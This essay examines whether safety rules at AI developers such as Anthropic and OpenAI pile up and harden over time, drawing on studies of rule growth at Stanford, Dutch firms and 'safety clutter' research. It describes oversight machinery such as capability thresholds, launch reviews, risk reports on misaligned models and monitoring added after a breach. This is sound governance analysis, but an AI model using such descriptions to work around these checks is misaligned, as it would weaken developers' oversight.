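# Do safety rules at AI developers pile up and become rigid over time?

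## What safety processes at AI developers are, and what would count as ossification

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use written procedures to decide whether staff may keep training a model, use it inside the company, or release it to the public. The written rules, required tests, reviews and reports behind those decisions make up a developer's *safety process*. Most of it is recent. Anthropic published its first policy for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

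Developers revise these documents often, on the view that experience improves them. The opposite worry, which predates AI, is that organisations find it easier to write rules than to remove them, and that the rules eventually *ossify*. A rule has ossified when it stays in force after it stops serving its purpose, because changing or removing it has become too hard.

### The written layers

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Two of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both companies use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model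 reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Safeguards must then be in place before release. At the Critical level above it, they must also be in place during development.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The officer also settles questions of interpretation, which gives them a good deal of power because the policy is written in such general terms. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company oversees the framework and can recommend updates. Researchers, security engineers and the executives who want to launch models then have to follow these documents.

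Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run every covered model through automated capability tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Where doubt remains, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff must also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how severe harm could come about, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains.

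The *launch review* is based on those two reports. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In September 2026, OpenAI designated a model Critical, the highest threshold, for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems if given the right tools, without a person guiding each step.

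A *system card* comes out with a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A *risk report* is broader and comes out less often. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its released models and some models in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company's own experts draft it, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the trust normally receive it afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. The reports are long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the analysis of one threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, takes up more than sixty pages.

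*Incident procedures* govern what staff do after something goes wrong, and outsiders know least about this layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes a section on incident response and disclosure. Anthropic says employees can report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The company says it then investigates, corrects what it can substantiate, and updates the board every quarter.

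Customers also have a layer of rules to follow, the *usage policy*, which sets out what they may not do with a model. Anthropic keeps it in a separate document from the RSP and revises it separately. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, Anthropic moved to block the use of its models to find new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

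### Two claims about what happens to the rules

The first claim, which developers make themselves, is that safety rules improve with use. On this view, which we call the improvement claim, staff apply a rule, discover where it fails, and tell someone with the authority to fix it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) called for comprehensive testing every three months. The company found that this led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. It also reports that the need to comply with the RSP drove it to build better classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI provides a clear example of removing unused text. In 2025 it removed the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework because those risk levels had played no operational part in the work.

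On the accumulation view, the same events instead make rules pile up, because incidents, new capabilities and new laws each bring rules and few people have a reason to remove any. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the stronger monitoring and security that the company introduced in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also rewriting its framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

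Rules also come to depend on one another, which is part of the accumulation claim. One example in the RSP is Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development. A model meets it if, roughly, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable". That label helps determine when a risk report must have an outside review, and when Anthropic's promises about matching its competitors' safety measures apply. Changing the threshold's definition therefore affects all of these requirements at once. So far this has not produced the reluctance to change the rule that one would expect. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, while conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

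### Counting births, revisions and suspensions

Testing the two claims requires a few terms, which a hypothetical company can illustrate. Suppose it starts with twenty rules, all written on the same day. In the first year it adds six more, and each addition is a *rule birth*. It also changes five of the original twenty, making five *revisions*, and deletes one, which is a *suspension*. That leaves fourteen of the original rules untouched. The company revises two of those fourteen in the second year and one of the remaining twelve in the third.

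The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens to a rule to which it has not yet happened. For a first revision, the yearly rates here are:

- year one: 5 ÷ 20 = 25%
- year two: 2 ÷ 14 ≈ 14%
- year three: 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8%

The denominator has to shrink because a rule that someone has already revised or deleted can no longer receive its first revision. Dividing by the original twenty each time would give 25%, 10% and 5%, and would exaggerate the decline. The decline is an example of *duration dependence*, the effect of the time since a rule last changed on the chance that it changes now. Each revision resets that time to zero.

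Now suppose the company writes seven new rules in the second year and nine in the third, and deletes none. Its rulebook has grown from 20 rules to 41, and births have risen along with it. If the existing rules caused the extra births, for instance because each one created gaps and conflicts that another rule was needed to fix, that would be positive *density dependence*. If the existing rules covered most problems, the company would add fewer rules as the rulebook grew, and the dependence would be negative. The counts alone cannot establish the cause, since a company that doubles its staff may write more rules just because it is larger.

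### What each claim predicts

| Measure | If revision improves the process | If rules accumulate and harden |
|---|---|---|
| Additions against removals | Suspensions follow once rules prove useless | Births outnumber suspensions year after year, even where old rules have lost their use |
| Time between revisions | Bad rules change soon, whatever their age | The chance of change falls with age, for bad rules as well as good ones |
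| Share of rules still serving their purpose | Stays high or rises | Falls |
| Adherence as rules multiply | Holds up, because developers repair rules that people keep missing | Falls, or people meet the letter and miss the purpose |

None of these measures is decisive alone. Additions could outnumber removals for a good reason, such as models becoming more dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. Adding a new rule like this is little evidence of whether the older rules are any good.

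Counting removals requires the same care. Anthropic keeps a roadmap of safety goals and moves completed or substantially altered ones to a public archive, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A goal on red-teaming that the company completed on 6 October 2026 left the roadmap on 19 October. Unlike a standing rule, a goal with a target date is supposed to go away, so counting finished goals as suspensions would overstate how often a developer removes its rules.

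The time between revisions is even harder to interpret. Ossification would produce a falling hazard rate, but so would success, since nobody needs to keep changing a rule that works. Revisions also have to be counted for each rule, because counting versions of a whole framework doesn't help much. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, but a framework can change every month while one bad paragraph in it stays the same.

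So the third measure matters most. Eleven of the invented company's original rules have stood unchanged for three years. If all eleven still catch problems, their age doesn't count against them. If three of them concern a product the company no longer sells, those three may have ossified, but one would still have to learn whether someone had tried and failed to remove them or nobody had got round to it.

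Anthropic's review of the RSP's first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, is an early data point on adherence. The company listed four areas where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but a single self-review cannot show whether adherence rises or falls as rules multiply.

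### Too many, too rigid, too weak

People who complain about safety bureaucracy often confuse three conditions that can occur separately: overload, safety clutter (procedures kept in the name of safety that do not make operations safer), and ossification. A company with four hundred rules that it rewrites every month is overloaded and may have a lot of clutter, but its rules are not ossified. Rules can also ossify at a company that has only ten of them, if nobody dares to change them, even though so few rules add little work. A company that loosens each rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient avoids both overload and ossification, but it loses the protection the rules provided.

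It is most important to distinguish rigidity from weakening, because fixing one can cause the other. Anthropic's earlier policies attached lists of required controls to its safety levels. For future models, the company has dropped that approach as "overly rigid" and now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. This is good evidence against ossification, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check, and Anthropic concedes that two developers may hold very different views of what a good argument is. The move from testing every three months to every six can likewise be seen as both making a rule less rigid and weakening it. Anthropic had just missed the shorter deadline by three days when it adopted the longer one.

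GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first RSP committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. On the day Anthropic replaced that policy, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, but granted that readers could easily have taken it for a binding promise. If Karnofsky is right, some of what looks like a broken rule was a revisable rule all along. Revising a rule that the public expected to be binding can still do harm, so ease of change cannot be the only test of a healthy process.

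It also matters whether a developer discloses that it has weakened a rule. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive unredacted risk reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them. This narrows internal scrutiny, but the company recorded the change and its reasons in the policy's change log. The case to look for is an unlogged change that makes a duty narrower, later or optional.

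### What outsiders can see

The public record covers safety frameworks well but includes little about the procedures used to carry them out. Anthropic posts old versions of the RSP, most with a marked-up copy showing the changes, so outsiders can track revisions. Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Outsiders cannot track changes to launch checklists, test protocols or the instructions staff follow during an incident. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses about tests and safeguards. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reported breaches, but says only that it may notify the public of serious ones. Any count of rules from published documents is therefore a minimum, and outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a developer follows its rules unless it chooses to report on itself.

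Rules can also move between documents. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, it said it would handle the subject through its usage rules and its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. A count of the rules in the Preparedness Framework alone would record this as a removal. Developers also put some rules in separate documents, so the total can grow while the main framework stays short. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second framework for its legal obligations, and Anthropic puts regulatory requirements that go beyond the RSP into separate documents.

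Developers may also do more than their written policies require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, described voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, a reader of the RSP will underestimate what Anthropic does, and will have no rule to cite if it stops. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes on-site work by four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their brief is to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and it is unclear whether they will learn much about the age and upkeep of the rules.

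## When organisations write new rules

Since AI developers' rulebooks are young and mostly private, the best evidence on how rulebooks grow comes from other kinds of organisation. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, traced the written rules of Stanford University from its founding in 1891 to 1987. Schulz (1998) found that the university he studied wrote new rules more slowly as its existing rules accumulated. Several studies of European companies and laws conflict with this finding less than they first appear to.

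### A century of rules at Stanford

Stanford is a useful case because it changed so much. It grew from a college of 500 students into a university of more than 12,000, with seven schools and over ninety departments and programmes, according to *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, Vakkuri's (2002) Finnish review of the book. The first president appointed staff and department heads himself, but power shifted towards the academics in the early 1900s.

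The researchers studied two sets of rules. The central administration wrote the administrative rules, which covered matters such as finance, buildings and staffing. The academic rules covered degrees, teaching duties and the appointment of professors. According to the *American Political Science Review*'s notice of *The Dynamics of Rules* (2002), the archive also included rules on tenure, purchasing and the student honour system. These rules governed the ordinary running of a university, and almost none concerned catastrophic risk.

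In this research, only new written rules count as births. The data leave out unwritten customs, although Vakkuri points out that these can matter far more than written rules. A new use for an old rule doesn't count as a birth either.

March and colleagues then used regression models to estimate how the rate of births varied with conditions inside and outside the university. This is a case study of one organisation, but it has many observations because the organisation has a long history. A common form for a model of this kind is:

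expected births in a year = exp(a + bN + other factors)

Here N is the number of rules already in force, and the other factors might include new legislation or student numbers. A negative b means that organisations write new rules more slowly as N grows (negative density dependence), and a positive b means that they write them faster.

New administrative rules followed problems closely. Stanford wrote more of them when public funding fell, government regulation of universities increased, student numbers rose, or the university set up new departments and programmes. New academic rules were less closely tied to such events, although new legislation increased their number too.

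The university's growth had no direct effect on the number of rules, although people usually assume that size makes organisations bureaucratic. March and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken the effect of age for an effect of size, because large organisations also tend to be old and have had more time to collect rules.

The age of the *rule regime* did matter. A rule regime is a period in which one general arrangement for making rules stays in place. Stanford's administrative regime began in 1961, when the university created an administrative guide. Rule-makers tend to think their own regime's rules are sensible, so they write and revise fewer rules as the regime ages. A new regime brings in people who see new problems in the old rules, and they write and revise more.

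Over the whole period, Stanford created more rules than it suspended, so the total grew, but not exponentially. The accumulation view is therefore right that the number of rules at Stanford increased, but wrong if it means that growth in rules causes further growth.

This evidence calls for caution. Ricard (2022), in *Unveiling the Rules of the Game in a Pluralistic Organization*, notes that the researchers measured attention to rules by counting mentions in documents such as meeting agendas, which miss informal discussions. The data also didn't support some of the book's hypotheses, including parts of the idea that changing one rule leads to changes in others, and the study covered only one university. Beck and Schulz (2000), in *Comparing Rule Histories in the U.S. and in Germany*, fitted identical models to American and German organisations and found similar patterns in how rules were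 revised and suspended, but this doesn't tell us whether the creation of new rules follows the same patterns everywhere.

### Schulz's test of whether rules breed rules

The sociologist Max Weber feared that rational administration would keep producing rules until they formed an "iron cage" around everyone. The strongest version of this view, which Schulz calls radical bureaucratisation, predicts that organisations write new rules faster as their rulebooks grow. Theories of organisational learning predict the opposite. If an organisation writes a rule when it meets a problem it has no answer for, each new rule leaves one fewer unanswered problem.

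Schulz tested these predictions on time series of rule production at a large American research university. He borrowed his approach from population ecology, which studies how a population's size affects its births and deaths. The rate of rule production declined as the number of rules rose. Larsen reports in *The Second Law of Bureaucracy* that Schulz named this result a law, which states that the number of rules keeps increasing, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A rulebook that goes from 200 rules to 210, then 218, then 224 would fit this law.

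The proposed explanation is *problem absorption*. Staff handle a new problem with a rule they already have, so the problem never reaches the people who would otherwise write another one. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* (Osadchiy, 2011) describes two ways Schulz thought this happens. In preemption, rule-makers are reluctant to write a second rule for a problem that already has one, because the two might conflict. In the *codification trap*, staff stretch established rules to cover new problems. Each time, they get better at using the old rule and learn nothing about the alternatives, so the old rule looks even more attractive the next time.

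Schulz also found that the university created more new rules after it suspended others. In his account, the problems that a suspended rule had dealt with return, and some of them lead to new rules. This evidence matters because a growing rulebook gets larger as the organisation ages, so a fall in the rate of new rules could be due to age alone. The increase after suspensions is harder to explain by age.

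The evidence for absorption isn't conclusive, though. An administrator who reorganises the purchasing rules might delete four and write three replacements. Births would then follow suspensions even though no absorbed problem had escaped. Larsen says Schulz found rule stretching to be very common, but counts of births can't show that directly. Osadchiy calls the evidence "indirect", which seems fairer to me than Larsen's description.

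### What stretching a rule costs

Osadchiy gives an example from a university department whose treasurer approved spending on research. The application form had a category for conference presentations, which covered registration fees and travel. Then the treasurer discovered that some conferences required participants to join the association that ran them, and the form did not mention membership fees. After thinking it over and consulting others, the treasurer decided that the conference category could cover these fees.

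This decision was sensible and created no new rule. But the department passed up a chance to set a policy for all membership fees, including those unrelated to a conference. The decision later attracted more awkward requests, which the treasurer also had to deal with.

Another of Osadchiy's examples comes from the port of Rotterdam. A bye-law of 1883 allowed permanent berths only for "liner services", meaning ships that kept a schedule and served many customers. Wm. H. Müller & Co. applied for a berth in 1891. Its ships ran mainly every two weeks, while most liners at the port ran daily or weekly. The bye-law did not say how often a liner had to sail. After some dispute the city council granted the request, which widened the category without changing the text.

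In cases like these the old rule may still work. But Schulz was pessimistic about the general pattern. As Larsen summarises the argument, organisations deal with their most serious problems first and write rules based on the best knowledge of the time. That knowledge then goes out of date while the rules stay. His example is the use of English weights and measures in American commerce, which persists because so many intricate rules depend on it. Stretching old rules to cover new problems makes this worse, since a rule written for one problem is unlikely to be the best answer to another.

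A falling rate of new rules could mean that the existing rules are good enough to cover most new cases, or that staff are forcing new cases into rules that no longer fit. In the second case, the rulebook stays short but the rules in it become rigid.

Osadchiy argues that absorption can change rules as well as stabilise them. People have to decide whether and how a rule applies to an odd case, and a series of such decisions can gradually change what the rule means. Sometimes they can't make the rule fit, so they improvise, grant an exception or break the rule. That can alert the rule-makers to the problem and lead to a new rule.

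### Evidence that rulebooks keep growing

The best-known contrary case is Gasunie, a heavily regulated Dutch gas transport company. *Do rules breed rules?* (Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn, 2018) combined archival counts of rules with interviews to study how external rules lead to rules inside the company. The stock of rules had increased substantially at the European Union, Dutch state and company levels. The interviews supported the idea that policymakers at the different levels were jointly responsible for excessive rule-making and, ultimately, for red tape in the company.

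The researchers call this mechanism a vertical cascade. A European rule might lead the Dutch government to write a national one, which then leads Gasunie to write a procedure. This differs from the breeding that Schulz tested, in which an organisation's own rules cause it to write more. Gasunie's experience shows that rules can produce rules, but not that the company's existing rulebook made it write new ones faster.

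In *The ecology of EU competition law*, the same two researchers measured the size of the legal rules and found that the stock had grown drastically, by more than pressures from outside the rule system could explain. This is closer to a direct challenge to Schulz, because it suggests that something within the body of rules drives growth. *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers*, their study of Dutch competition law between 1962 and 2010, also found drastic increases in every stock they measured.

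The closest comparison for rule births is *Ecology of national rule birth* (van Witteloostuijn and de Jong, 2010), which studied Dutch higher education law from 1960 to 2004. It modelled births as the result of the existing rules, the characteristics of ministers and other rule-makers, and the institutions in which they worked. It used negative binomial regression, a technique for counts, such as births per year, that vary more than a simple random process would allow. *Changing national rules*, a companion study of the same law, looked at rule changes, which are the most common event in the life of a rule.

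*Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, a recent student thesis by Van Hal, says that the Dutch higher education studies, like most of the literature, support the view that rules breed rules. I would not rely too heavily on this count. It also lists March and colleagues as supporters, although they found that rule growth at Stanford was not exponential and that removing rules made room for new ones. Much of the supporting evidence also comes from a small group of researchers studying one country, and van Witteloostuijn was involved in most of it.

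In *How Politics Shapes the Growth of Rules*, Jakobsen and Mortensen (2014) examined all Danish primary laws and administrative rules from 1989 to 2011, sorted into twenty policy areas. They concluded that explanations in which rules generate more rules also need to account for politics.

Not all bodies of law grow, either. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, by Jennings, Schulz and colleagues, traces a regional water law over ninety years. Several times, the law expanded gradually, mostly through revisions of existing sections, and then shrank rapidly. It ended up smaller and tighter. Court rulings, changes of governing party and shocks such as war drove the expansion. But Ricard points out that reforms moved parts of the law into other acts, which the study did not track. Some of the apparent shrinkage may therefore reflect rules that moved to those acts.

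### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the total number of rules from the rate at which new ones are written. Schulz found that the rate fell while the total kept rising, so a study that finds more rules at the end of forty years than at the beginning does not contradict him. A contradictory study would have to show that having more rules led to more new ones being written, with other causes held constant.

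Whether rule-making appears to have slowed or sped up also depends on whether one counts legal acts or the obligations in them. Van Hal shows that the number of legal acts the EU adopts each year has fallen on average, while the number of regulatory sentences in them has risen. A regulatory sentence is one that places an obligation on somebody, usually with "shall" or "must". Van Hal's own calculation, for energy and for economic and monetary policy, shows a continuous rise in the obligations in force, with faster growth in recent years.

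The organisations also differ in who writes the rules. A university administrator who meets a new problem can often decide that an existing rule covers it. A company facing a new legal requirement has less freedom to do that, and a minister may want a new law because it is new. Existing rules should therefore absorb more new problems where the people who meet those problems can interpret the rules than where the demand for a rule comes from outside. I think this is the most plausible explanation for the contrast between Stanford and Gasunie, but nobody has tested it by studying both kinds of organisation in the same way.

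Finally, rules can multiply without appearing in official archives. Ricard followed a single rule at the Université du Québec à Montréal from 1968 to 2019, in the official texts and in six departments. Departments developed conventions, alternative practices, tools and eventually formal rules of their own around the official rule. Official counts would miss most of these. Ricard also suggests that managers sometimes write a rule to calm a conflict without solving the underlying problem.

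### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how much depends on the relation between births and existing rules. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose three organisations each start with 20 rules and remove 2% of their rules every year. They differ only in how they write new ones:

- The *steady* organisation writes 10 new rules a year, whatever it already has.
- The *absorbing* organisation writes 10·exp(−0.005N) new rules a year, where N is the current number. Every additional 100 rules reduces its birth rate by about 39%.
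- The *breeding* organisation writes 0.05N new rules a year, or one for every twenty it has.

A rulebook stops growing when the organisation removes rules as fast as it writes them. For the steady organisation this means 10 = 0.02N, so the stock settles at 500 rules. For the absorbing organisation it means 10·exp(−0.005N) = 0.02N, which holds near N = 192, where about 3.8 rules are written and removed each year. The breeding organisation never reaches a balance, because the rules it writes each year exceed those it removes by 3% of the stock. Its stock therefore doubles roughly every 23 years.

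| Years elapsed | Steady | Absorbing | Breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 108 | 86 | 27 |
| 50 | 325 | 173 | 88 |
| 100 | 436 | 189 | 384 |
| Long run | 500 | about 192 | no limit |

The breeding organisation has the fewest rules for more than seventy years. After a decade, the absorbing organisation has more than three times as many, although its total will eventually level off. So we cannot tell which process is at work from the size of a young organisation's rulebook or from a few years of rapid growth. We would need to know how existing rules affect the rate at which new ones are written.

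The model also shows why removing rules can have less effect than expected. If all three organisations double their removal rate to 4% a year, the steady one ends up with 250 rules, half as many as before. The absorbing one falls only from 192 to about 130, because it writes new rules faster as its stock shrinks. This matches the rebound Schulz found after suspensions. The breeding organisation's stock still grows by 1% a year.

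Now suppose that the absorbing organisation meets 20% more problems each year, instead of a constant number, so that its births are 10·1.2^t·exp(−0.005N) after t years. With removals back at 2%, its births triple within ten years, from 9 a year to about 27, and its stock rises from 20 rules to about 170. The stock no longer has a ceiling, and in the long run it grows by roughly 35 rules a year.

If problems arrive faster than existing rules can resolve them, the number of new rules can rise along with the total, even though each existing rule still reduces the number of new ones. A researcher who looked only at the rules might conclude that existing rules were causing new ones. This could explain some of the disagreement between the studies, since rules are much easier to count than the problems that prompted them.

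### A young company with new problems every year

An AI developer is more like this last case than like Stanford in 1987. Schulz's explanation for why organisations write new rules more slowly over time depends on unfamiliar problems becoming rarer. A company whose models gain new abilities every year has little reason to expect that. Like Gasunie, it also faces demands from regulators, which add rules even when its own rulebook already covers the subject. I therefore expect developers to keep writing rules at a high rate for some time, even if absorption works exactly as Schulz describes.

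The effect of the company's own growth is less clear. Stanford's size had no direct effect, but *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) found a strong effect of size in a study of how rules spread between communities on the discussion site Reddit from 2011 to 2023. Larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule tested. Older ones were less likely to adopt several kinds of specialised and procedural rules, such as those on spam and hate speech, but more likely to adopt rules against off-topic posts. Reddit communities resemble AI developers more than a university does in that they are young and can easily copy one another. But volunteers run them, and a rule about spam takes far less work to adopt than a new safety test.

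Copying could matter a good deal, given how quickly other developers followed Anthropic's first RSP with their own policies. A rule that one company copies from another counts as a birth, even if the borrower hasn't faced the problem itself.

We should also be careful about measuring births per year. The laws of cricket are an odd but helpful comparison. *Three Centuries of the Laws of Cricket Reveal Core Principles* (2026) mostly measures changes in the rules against the number of matches played, and reports that this was more informative than measuring them against time. The cumulative number of matches accounted for about 93% of the variation in the length of the rules. Two quantities that both rise for three centuries will tend to fit each other well, so this is weak evidence about causes. Still, births per launch would be a fairer measure for AI developers than births per year, because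 a company that doubles its number of launches gives its staff twice as many occasions to discover a gap in the rules.

Stretching old rules to cover new cases is the part of Schulz's account that probably does carry over to AI developers. Anthropic's RSP is worded generally and has one officer to interpret it, which makes it close to ideal for absorbing new cases. A developer might have a required test for chatbots that answer one question at a time, and then build an agent that works alone for days. Staff could decide that the old test covers the agent, run it, and record a pass. No rule would be written or revised, and the public documents would not change.

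Rewriting a whole framework might interrupt this, if it makes people re-examine the old rules as a new regime does at Stanford. Between rewrites, if a developer's models keep changing, I would worry more about a fall in the rate of new rules than a rise, unless the company could show how it had decided that the old rules still fit.

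## Why incidents add rules that seldom go away

Until something goes wrong, staff can often stretch an old rule to cover a new problem. After an accident, this is much harder to defend, and somebody usually writes a new rule. Safety researchers argue that these rules then tend to stay, because organisations have many occasions to add a safety rule and few to remove one. Research on drug companies and financial firms, however, describes attention to safety rising after a failure and then fading. Both can be true, since a rule can remain on paper long after people stop paying attention to it.

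### How a response becomes permanent

Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes a company whose drivers had to write their route and rest stops on a form and get a manager to sign it before a journey. A couple of years later, the company fitted its vehicles with monitoring equipment that let an operations centre see where every driver was at any hour, but the drivers still had to fill in the form. When Provan asked why, staff first said they needed to know where people were going, then conceded that they probably didn't need the form any more. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, heard a very similar story from a building contractor, and the two accounts may be about the same company.

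Many rules of this kind begin with an investigation. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, says in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that every accident leads to an investigation, and the investigators recommend more procedures or checklists. Shire objects that an accident doesn't prove that anything needs to change, let alone that one particular change is right.

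After an incident, people look for someone to blame, so doing nothing is risky for managers. They have to show that they have responded, and a new rule is an easy way to do that. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that what organisations do to manage safety is primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. If this is right, a new form can serve much of its purpose on the day the company announces it, long before anyone could know whether it prevents accidents.

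Shire says that in all the organisations his group studied, people could add a safety activity without evidence but needed strong evidence to remove one.

No one later has to justify keeping the rule. Provan points out that every audit, meeting and safety plan is a chance to add something, but there are very few chances to remove anything. An employee who wants to drop a form has to raise the subject unprompted, and then risks seeming not to care about safety. Colleagues may also warn that everyone will go to jail if an accident happens after the form is dropped. Shire calls the result a "ratchet effect", in which safety activities grow in number and complexity over time.

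When accidents are rare, the evidence needed to remove a rule can be almost impossible to collect. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, and adds a check that might reduce this to 2%. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 82% (0.98¹⁰) if the check works and about 66% (0.96¹⁰) if it does nothing. Since ten years without an accident is likely either way, the company would learn very little from it about whether the check works.

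Still, it can be sensible to ask for more evidence before removing a rule than before adding one, because keeping a useless check wastes staff time, while removing a useful one could lead to deaths. This argument is especially strong for frontier safety frameworks, which concern harms on a larger scale than AI has caused so far. It becomes weaker as rules multiply, because each useless check takes time away from the useful ones.

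### Safety clutter

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker (2018) introduced the term *safety clutter*, which covers useless roles, activities, procedures and documents. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the three mechanisms proposed in the 2018 paper as duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

Duplication means doing several things that serve the same function. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues about written safety plans for building work that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Because nobody read them, companies added short cards on which workers assess the hazards before they start, but kept the long plans. The representative saw the cards as repeating the same hazard controls.

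Generalisation means applying a rule where it doesn't belong, for instance by making office staff follow the same protocols as people who do dangerous work in the field. Provan gives the example of permits required before high-risk jobs. Some companies began requiring them for every job, which meant five or ten times as many permits. Workers became quick at filling them in and stopped treating the roughly 20% of jobs that were dangerous differently from the rest. According to Shire, even attempts to simplify rules can have this effect. When a company replaces several specialised rules with one general rule, more people may have to follow requirements that make no sense for their work.

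Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a detailed procedure. In Provan's example, a company wants drivers to check a vehicle before using it. Managers first require a form for every trip, then require drivers to submit it through a phone app.

The 2018 paper drew on organisations that the Griffith group had studied. Raheemy and colleagues describe it as a theoretical explanation that was little help in identifying clutter in a particular activity. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much of a typical safety programme is clutter, or how quickly clutter builds up.

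For their own study, the researchers held three focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026). They identified eleven types of clutter in four families. Only one family consists of activities that have little value in themselves. The other three consist of useful activities that become wasteful because of how an organisation designs, delivers or uses them. The same activity can therefore be valuable at one company and clutter at another, so reading an AI developer's published rules is not enough to identify which of its safety activities are clutter.

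One of Provan's stories shows how a rule can seem to work when it doesn't. Managers at a mine were proud of the cards on which workers noted hazards before each job. Their evidence that the cards worked was that people filled them in. Provan and the managers went through a month's supply, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes. This doesn't quite prove that the cards were useless, because some workers may have noticed a hazard, fixed it and recorded nothing. But counting completed cards would never have given the managers a reason to drop them.

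Provan also claims that clutter makes organisations less safe, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries. Lim and colleagues, who interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry, note that the effects of removing supposed clutter remain untested. The researchers are also a small, connected group. Rae, Provan and Shire all worked at Griffith, and Helen Lingard contributed to both construction studies. Their work makes a good case that useless safety rules exist and persist in industries such as construction and mining, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

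### Do people overlook removal?

Part of the problem may be that people don't think of removing things. Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz tested this in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (*Nature*, 2021). In their initial observations, according to Scientific American's *Our Brain Typically Overlooks This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy*, they asked 91 people to make a pattern symmetrical by adding or removing coloured boxes, and only 18 chose removal. They also examined 651 suggestions sent to an incoming university president, of which only 11% proposed removing an existing regulation, practice or programme.

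The researchers then ran eight experiments with more than 1,500 people. In one, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block. They would earn a dollar for succeeding, minus ten cents for each block they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat directly on the base. Of the people told only about the cost of adding blocks, 41% removed it. Of those also told that removing pieces was free, almost two thirds did.

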